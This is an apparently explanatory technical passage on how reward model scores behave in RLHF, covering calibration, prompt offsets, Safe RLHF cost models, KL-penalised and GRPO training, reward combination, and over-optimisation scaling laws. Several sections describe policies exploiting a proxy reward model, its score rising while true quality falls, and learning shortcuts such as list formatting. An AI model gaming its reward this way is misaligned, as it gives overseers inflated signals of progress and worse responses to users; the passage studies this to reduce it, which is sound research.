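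Peng and colleagues tested calibration on RM-Bench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. They used half of the pairs to fit a slope and a constant that convert score margins into probabilities, then measured the calibration error on the other half. The error was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM. WildReward's accuracy was 77 to 78% on all pairs and 87% on pairs with a margin above 0.2 points, which made up about half of the total.

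So the size of WildReward's margins is informative, but the test provides little evidence about the fixed scale. The fitted slope would have corrected a wrong unit, and comparing responses to the same prompt cancels the zero point. The test also compared WildReward only with ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings too, so the result doesn't show an advantage over Bradley–Terry training.

A second test bears more directly on comparisons between prompts. It used 948 responses from held-out conversations, each labelled by whether the user reacted positively or negatively, and measured how often a randomly chosen positive example scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one. WildReward did clearly better than several conventional reward models.

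This is the property Peng and colleagues wanted, but the test favours their model in two ways. Its labels came from the same kind of automatic sorting as the training data, while the other models had never learned to predict users' follow-up messages. Each query also had only one response, so if users complain more about some tasks than others, a model could do well by recognising the task without assessing how well the response handled it.

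### Right or wrong, safe or unsafe

With yes-or-no labels, developers can train the head to output the log-odds that a response has some property. Correctness verifiers, including the outcome reward models described earlier, work this way. If r is the score for a solution, the estimated probability that it is correct is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a single score in place of a margin. If 73 of 100 similar solutions are correct, the loss is lowest at a score of about 1.0, and a score of zero means a 50% chance. Adding four points to every score would turn that 73% into 99%, and the 27 wrong solutions would make the loss much higher.

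The scale's zero is now fixed, but its unit is less firmly fixed. A verifier that classifies every training solution correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proved that pairwise margins grow in the same way. A score of 8 may therefore be high only because training went on for a long time.

The zero also depends on whose solutions the verifier was trained on. Suppose the verifier can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on some type of problem. Its best score is then the log-odds of the overall success rate. If a weak model wrote the training solutions and got 20% right, that score is −1.4. If a stronger model that gets 80% right later writes the solutions being scored, the correct score would be +1.4, but the verifier would still output −1.4 because it can't detect the change.

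The best-known example in safety is the cost model of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Their workers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together:

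loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

Here σ is the logistic function, C is a response's cost, "worse" is the more harmful of the two responses, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

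If the two sets of instructions for poisoning a neighbour's dog have costs of 3.0 and 1.0, with the clearer set judged more harmful, the three loss terms are 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31. Subtracting four points from both costs leaves the first term at 0.13 but raises the other two to 1.31 and 3.05. Ordinary pairwise training uses only the first term, so it would not distinguish the two versions. The other two terms rise because both responses are labelled unsafe, and a centring penalty does not take those labels into account.

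Dai and colleagues needed a meaningful zero because their policy training raises the penalty on harmful responses when the average cost is above a threshold. On test data from three rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the safety label for 85 to 96% of responses, and the model ranked 74 to 76% of pairs correctly. The sign was most accurate in the first round. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful responses, and these may be harder to classify.

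In another experiment, using a plain safety classifier as the cost made the policy much less harmless. A classifier learns only the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, whereas comparisons also show which of two unsafe responses is worse. The result fits the idea that policy training needs both the boundary and the ranking.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. When a response is safe but slightly riskier than another safe response, the comparison pushes its cost up and its label pushes the cost down. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels. In a worked example, the researchers calculate that this two-to-one ratio is enough to raise a safe response's cost to about +0.1.

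But the loss above includes both responses' labels every time a pair appears, so comparisons can't outnumber labels as they do in the example. With equal numbers of each, the same calculation gives the response a cost of −0.45, which counts as safe. The example also fixes the safer response's cost at −0.9. If training can lower that too, costs of −10 and −5 satisfy the comparison and both labels almost perfectly.

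Safe responses do get positive costs in practice. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model gave that response a cost of 0.80. Pandit and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to alarming words, which is a more convincing explanation than the arithmetic.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 examples, without comparisons, and it outputs a probability between 0 and 1. They report better results than Safe RLHF, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found for a classifier. However, they also changed the data and the policy training, and they acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cost model's contribution. The boundary between safe and unsafe also means something different in each model. Pandit and colleagues labelled anything that could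 help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the user intended, so a response could be classed as safe by one model and unsafe by the other without either being wrong.

### A label for "neither"

Dai and colleagues interpret their loss using the Bradley–Terry model. They introduce an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with its cost fixed at zero. Labelling a response unsafe is then the same as judging it more harmful than this imaginary one. Adding a constant to the costs of real responses therefore changes only one side of the comparison.

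Economists use the same device when they model shoppers' choices. Sales figures for two brands show which one people like better, but not whether they like either. Economists therefore add an "outside option", usually buying nothing, and set its utility to zero. Preference data could include one too, if raters could answer "neither is acceptable". For two responses, the probabilities would be

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))
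P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

with the matching formula for B. The 1 is the outside option, since exp(0) = 1. Here are the scores of A and B from the running example, before and after we subtract four points:

| Scores of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| −2.0 and −3.0 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |

In both rows, 73.1% of the people who choose a response choose A. The share who reject both responses shows which row is right, separately for each prompt. Each vote for "neither" would push both scores down, which an ordinary comparison cannot do.

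Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had such an option: they could mark "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that choosing the better one was pointless. Their guidelines include the example of a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. The researchers excluded these votes from training, so the information they held about absolute quality went unused.

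The outside option handles duplicate responses badly. A response with a score of zero is acceptable to half of raters when they see it alone. If they see two identical copies, the formula predicts that two-thirds will accept one, although a second copy can't make anyone accept a text they had rejected. Asking about each response separately, as Dai and colleagues did, avoids this problem. With either method, the meaning of zero depends on the standard of acceptability the raters applied, so their instructions need to define that standard.

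### Predicted win rates against a reference

Developers who have only a pairwise reward model can use a real response as the fixed opponent. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the prompt offset, as in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, then apply the logistic function:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

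The reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the response to the reference, so a reward of 0.5 means that the two are equally good. With several references, Fu and colleagues average the probabilities to get a predicted win rate. Response A scores 2.0, so its probabilities of being preferred to references that score 1.0 and 6.0 are 73% and 2%, which average to 37%. Averaging the reference scores first and then computing a single probability would give 18%.

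Without the subtraction, the result would depend on the arbitrary zero, as it does in *BaseReward*. Fu and colleagues tested S-shaped functions of this kind with and without the subtraction, and the versions with it consistently won more often. They argue that the policy starts out similar to the references, so its early rewards lie where the curve is steepest and the policy learns fastest.

Two policies, each with two billion weights, were trained for one pass through the data, one on raw scores and the other on predicted win rates. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared their responses with those of the starting model. After an adjustment for length, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on predicted win rates won 70.8%.

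Fu and colleagues found that predicted and measured win rates agreed well only before the policy began to exploit the reward model. During training on the raw scores, the reward model's scores kept rising while the measured win rate fell. Because the reference scores were fixed, the predicted win rate would have kept rising too, even as the policy collapsed. Limiting the reward to a range between 0 and 1 reduced this exploitation in their experiments, but it doesn't make the prediction correct.

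### When a fixed scale stops being fixed

Training on grades brings back the problem that led developers to use comparisons, which is that people use scales differently. Suppose one grader gives everything a point less than the others do. Her strictness adds noise if she grades responses to all kinds of prompts, but if she grades most of the programming prompts, the model learns a prompt offset that lowers scores for programming. HelpSteer2's developers reduced this problem by collecting three to five grades per response, dropping outliers and averaging the rest.

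A grade may also be relative to the prompt. "Perfectly helpful" describes how well a response meets a request, so a one-word answer about the capital of Australia and a complete explanation of a tax rule can both deserve a 4. Equal scores then mean that the two responses met their requests equally well, though one may be more valuable or harder to write. Anyone who wants to compare value across prompts has to ask raters to grade value.

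Even if the training grades are perfect, scores match the grading scale only where the model predicts grades accurately. A linear head's output has no upper or lower limit, so a regression model trained on grades from 0 to 4 can give an unfamiliar response a 6. That error is easy to see, but a 3.8 for a response that deserves a 1 looks normal. Training a policy against these scores pushes it toward such responses because they earn a high reward. Developers can check for these errors by having people grade a sample of new responses on the original scale.

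Language models that grade responses in writing, for instance from 1 to 5, have these problems too. Their grades have a stated minimum and maximum, and no pairwise loss has left an arbitrary offset for each prompt. But a model needs instructions that define a 4, just as a human grader does, and models differ in how they apply them, as the video ratings in *RewardVerse* showed. A model could also grade some topics more strictly than others, as a human can. The scale remains unchecked until someone compares the model's grades with human grades on a range of prompts.

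## What each use of the score requires

Developers use the same score to pick one response out of sixteen, train a policy, filter a dataset and plot progress. To find out what a use needs from the score, we can change the scores and check whether the result changes. Four changes matter:

- A global shift adds one constant to every score.
- A prompt offset adds a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.
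- A rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number.
- An order-preserving transformation, such as replacing each score r with exp(r), may stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

In this table, "yes" means that the result stays the same.

| Use | Global shift | Prompt offset | Rescaling | Order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response to one prompt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
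| Predicting what share of people prefer a response | yes | yes | no | no |
| Policy training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy | yes | yes | no | no |
| The same, with a fixed reward for unfinished responses | no | no | no | no |
| Policy training on scores standardised within each prompt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding up several reward models, when one of them changes | yes | yes | no | no |
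| Keeping the top 30% of a pool from many prompts | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Keeping every response above a fixed cut-off | no | no | no | no |
| Finding which of two policies has the higher mean score on the same prompts | yes | yes | yes | no |

The rows on policy training describe the policy that training aims for. Real training runs can stop well short of it.

### Picking the best of several responses

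In best-of-n selection, a policy writes n responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so response A beats B whether their scores are 2.0 and 1.0, −8.0 and −9.0, or 7.4 and 2.7. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for this use, however small the differences between its scores.

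Policy training needs more from a reward model than the correct ranking of responses, so a reward model that is better for selection may not be better for training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four reward models in both roles. The first had 13 billion weights, and the other three had more training data, 70 billion weights, or both. When the reward models picked the best of 16 responses, the three upgrades raised average test performance by 1.4 to 4.2 points over the first model. When the same reward models supplied the reward for PPO, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +0.6 points. The two averages cover somewhat different tests, but most of the benefit did not carry over to PPO.

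### Training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

In policy training, developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty. For one prompt, the objective is

average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

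The best possible policy has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this expression into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

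The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose that the reference policy writes A and B from the running example half the time each:

| Scores of A and B | β | A under the best policy | B under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 12.0 and 11.0 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 4.0 and 2.0 | 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
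| 2.0 and 1.0 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 7.4 and 2.7 (exp of 2.0 and 1.0) | 1 | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Adding 10 to both scores multiplies both probabilities by the same factor before normalization, and Z grows by that factor too, so the final probabilities don't change. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, because only r/β enters the formula. A β that worked for one reward model may therefore be far too small or too large for another whose scores are on a different scale.

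The 73.1% equals the Bradley–Terry preference for A only because β is 1 and the reference policy is evenly split. In general, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp(margin/β). Ivison and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in most runs, so a one-point margin would multiply the odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. Their policies trained for one pass through the prompts, which is very unlikely to have changed the odds that much.

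Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built DPO on this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, which is the prompt offset. Their first two lemmas state that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and have the same best policy under the penalty. This kind of training therefore doesn't need the prompt offsets, which comparisons can't determine.

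*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) also proves that, under mild assumptions, every set of equivalent rewards includes one of the form β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This is why DPO can train a policy directly, without a scoring head. Subtracting β log Z from each score gives the reward in this form. For A and B with β = 1, log Z is 1.62, so the scores become 0.38 and −0.62. A response that scores zero is now equally likely under the trained policy and the reference policy. A score above zero still doesn't mean that a response is good, because the better of two terrible responses would also score above zero.

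An experiment in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with the second lemma. Subtracting a prompt-specific reference value from the scores did not change the results of PPO training.

Offsets can still add noise during training, because each update uses only a few sampled responses. The simplest algorithm raises a response's probability in proportion to its score. If all scores are 100 points too high, it strongly reinforces whatever it samples, and the errors cancel only over many samples. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the score. PPO uses its value model's estimate, and a simpler method called RLOO uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

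### Where the zero and the scale come back

Developers often add rules that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, Ivison and colleagues gave a large negative reward, such as −10, to responses that hit the length limit. A reward of −10 is 11 points below B's score of 1.0. But subtracting 12 from both scores for this prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, and A would then score −10 and B −11, so an unfinished response would tie with A and beat B.

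The effect of the penalty also depends on the model's score scale. In Nadaf's measurements, the average margin on helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Ten points is about one and a half times the average margin for Skywork and more than a hundred times the average margin for ArmoRM. To avoid both problems, a developer could set the penalty relative to the scores of finished responses to the same prompt, for example two average margins below the lowest score.

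Normalising the scores can also make the offsets affect the policy again, even though they cancel from every margin. Suppose a developer divides all scores by their standard deviation over many prompts, to make β easier to choose. In the running example, the four raw scores have a standard deviation of 2.86, so A's margin over B shrinks to 0.35 and the best policy with β = 1 writes A 59% of the time. Centring each prompt's scores on zero first would remove the offsets and lower the standard deviation to 0.79. The margin would then be 1.26, and the best policy would write A 78% of the time.

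Ivison and colleagues (2024) chose not to normalise the scores in their PPO experiments. They reported that the output ranges of reward models could differ greatly, but that their experiments were "quite robust to such variation". Three of the four other PPO implementations they compared normalised rewards. Their remark appears in an appendix on implementation, and no separate experiment supports it.

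Part of the explanation may be that they standardised the advantages in each batch. An advantage measures how much better a token turned out than the value model had predicted. Standardising keeps training steps a similar size when scores double, but it doesn't restore the balance between the score and the penalty, because both are part of the same advantage and shrink together. The researchers also tuned β and used a lower value of 0.0325 with their 70-billion-weight reward models.

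This balance doesn't arise when β is zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained most of their policies without the penalty. They expected rescaling the score to make little difference, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the loss.

### Why small differences slow training

The spread of scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Suppose that a policy writes A with probability p and B otherwise. Shifting its preference slightly towards A raises the average score at a rate of

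p × (1 − p) × (r_A − r_B)

At p = 0.5, the rate is 0.25 for a margin of 1.0 and 0.025 for a margin of 0.1. The rate is also tiny if the policy almost never produces A, even when the margin is large.

Razin and colleagues measure how much the scores of a policy's own responses to a prompt differ by taking their variance, which they call the reward variance. It equals half the average squared margin between two such responses. They prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on the time is ten times larger. This holds for improvement in true quality as well as in the score, even if the reward model orders every pair correctly.

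To test the theory, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality and trained five reward models to imitate its preferences. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's order but separated responses less. After putting the scores on a common scale, the researchers used each model to train a policy with 2.8 billion weights. Here are two of the five imitators, the sixth model and ArmoRM itself:

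| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM's order, less separation | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imitators raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer an inaccurate model. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner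 under the imitators and could fall.

Multiplying the scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so developers can fix low variance this way if all margins are too small by the same factor, though it also weakens the penalty relative to the score. Scaling can't help a reward model that separates responses the policy seldom writes but barely separates the common ones. The variance also depends on the policy, and Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on the starting policy.

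### Standardising within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the choice of scale. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm standardises their scores:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For a group of two with scores of 2 and 1, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 1.001 and 1.000 have a mean of 1.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, and their advantages are also +1 and −1. (Programs often add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the second pair would get ±0.83.)

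Prompt offsets and rescaling therefore don't affect the advantages, and β keeps its weight when developers switch to a reward model with larger margins. But if the gap of 0.001 is only noise in the reward model, it still changes the policy nearly as much as a real difference would. Low reward variance no longer slows learning on such a prompt, but what the policy learns may be worthless.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy gives eight answers to each question. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles each answer's effect on the update; if only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the effect triples. Questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore gain influence relative to those it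 solves half the time, which may be unintended. Subtracting the mean without dividing, much as RLOO does, avoids this weighting and doesn't magnify noise, but the scale of the scores then matters again.

A fixed penalty for unfinished responses is especially harmful when rewards are standardised. If three finished responses score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the best and worst are 2.45 apart after standardisation. Adding one unfinished response with a reward of −10 raises the standard deviation from 0.41 to 4.99, which leaves those two responses only 0.20 apart. The policy then learns to finish its responses but learns little about which finished response is better.

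Standardising scores within a group preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so transforming the scores beforehand can change the result even if their order stays the same. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If we first replace each score r with exp(r), they become 1.37, −0.36 and −1.00, and training now pushes the middle response's probability down.

### Adding several rewards together

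Developers who want responses to be both helpful and harmless may train a reward model for each quality and add the scores. As in ensembles that average scores, prompt offsets don't change how responses to the same prompt compare, but rescaling one model's scores changes its weight in the sum.

Even with matched scales, a sum lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses by how likely each is to be preferred to a reference response:

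| | Preferred on first quality | Preferred on second quality | Sum of log-odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Response 0 | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw scores tie, although response 0 is more likely than not to lose on the first quality. The researchers propose transforming each score before adding:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is a reference value for the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference, or the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. It rises almost point for point with the score well below the reference, and levels off towards zero above it.

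The reward is a logarithm because of the formula for the best policy. A response is "good" here if people would prefer it to the reference. If the aim is a policy that writes like the reference policy but produces only good responses, each response's probability should be proportional to π_ref(y) × P(good). The best policy has the form π_ref(y) × exp(u/β), so with β = 1 the reward u must be log P(good). Adding two such rewards multiplies the two probabilities, which gives the probability that the response is good in both ways, assuming the two judgements are independent for any given response.

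The transformation also reduces the reward for improving responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw scores and β = 1, the best policy favours the second by an extra factor of 10, compared with 1.01 with transformed scores. A reward model can hardly distinguish such responses reliably, so the smaller factor seems safer.

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used PPO to train a small language model on each reward and on both together. When they trained on harmlessness alone, the references were variations of "I can't answer that". When they trained on helpfulness alone, the reference was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting policy's responses to the prompt would fall below. In these single-reward experiments, transformed rewards gave higher win rates than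 raw ones at every distance from the starting policy. Combining transformed rewards also worked better than combining raw ones, even with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. Policies trained on transformed rewards relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

One of the judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. A second judge, a general-purpose language model, also favoured the transformed rewards in the single-reward tests.

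The reference value has to be specific to the prompt. When researchers applied log σ to the raw score, which is the same as using a reference value of zero for every prompt, the policy did worse than with no transformation. This happened because the score's offset varies by prompt. Where the offset is high, the reward flattens out before the responses are good, and where it is low, the transformation has almost no effect.

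The scale of the score matters for the same reason. If margins are twice the true log-odds, the reward flattens out after half as much improvement as it should.

### Keeping responses above a cut-off

Filtering by a cut-off requires scores that are comparable across prompts. In the running example, a cut-off of zero keeps A and B and discards C and D. With offsets of −4 for the first prompt and +6 for the second, the same cut-off keeps C and D instead.

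Keeping the top 30% of a pool requires slightly less of the score, because the selection doesn't depend on the score's overall zero or unit. The selection still depends on the offsets, although *Poolwise* found that raw scores selected better responses than centred ones.

Developers can avoid comparing scores across prompts by filtering within each prompt. Keeping the top quarter of the responses to every prompt requires only that the scores rank those responses correctly. Keeping every response predicted to beat a reference at least 73% of the time means keeping those that score at least 1.0 above it, which requires calibrated score differences. When no response to a prompt is good, the first rule still keeps the best of them, and the second may too unless the reference is good.

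### Reading a training curve

During policy training, developers usually plot the mean score of the policy's responses. A rising curve shows that this reward model is scoring the responses higher, but they may not be better.

The curve can also rise when the policy hasn't changed. Suppose a policy always writes A for prompts like the first and C for prompts like the second. Its mean score is −0.5 on a batch with equal numbers of both, but 0.75 if three-quarters of the prompts are like the first. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts removes this effect.

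Quality can fall even when the rise in score is real. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but as optimisation increased, labellers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

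Measuring the effect precisely takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with three million to three billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against these smaller "proxy" models with PPO and with best-of-n selection. To make the curves comparable, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

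The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses, and the gain falls to zero by d = 5. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after choosing from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

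Random errors in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then a response that scores one point higher on the proxy has a gold score half a point higher on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and the policy might then write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

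Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not its gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much like stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

A developer who chooses the reward model with the steepest training curve can end up with an inaccurate one. In Razin and colleagues' tests of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting policy, but it was inaccurate, and the policies' true quality did not rise to match.

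In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe with a simple formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on different amounts of this data. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

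The peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M alone explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. The square root of log M had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

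Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain, using a simplified model in which response quality follows a normal distribution. The limit is proportional to the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. With more comparisons, a developer can usefully move the policy further from its reference, but the useful divergence grows only in proportion to log M. In the version of the model that reaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, so optimising beyond that point brings no further gain but does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy with worse errors.

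To check that the result didn't depend on best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues also applied the formula for the best policy directly, weighting each of the 8,192 responses by the exponential of its scaled proxy score. The peaks followed the same pattern. But they didn't train any policies, and a trained policy can write responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model as the judge, so any error that the gold model shares with its proxies would count as an improvement.
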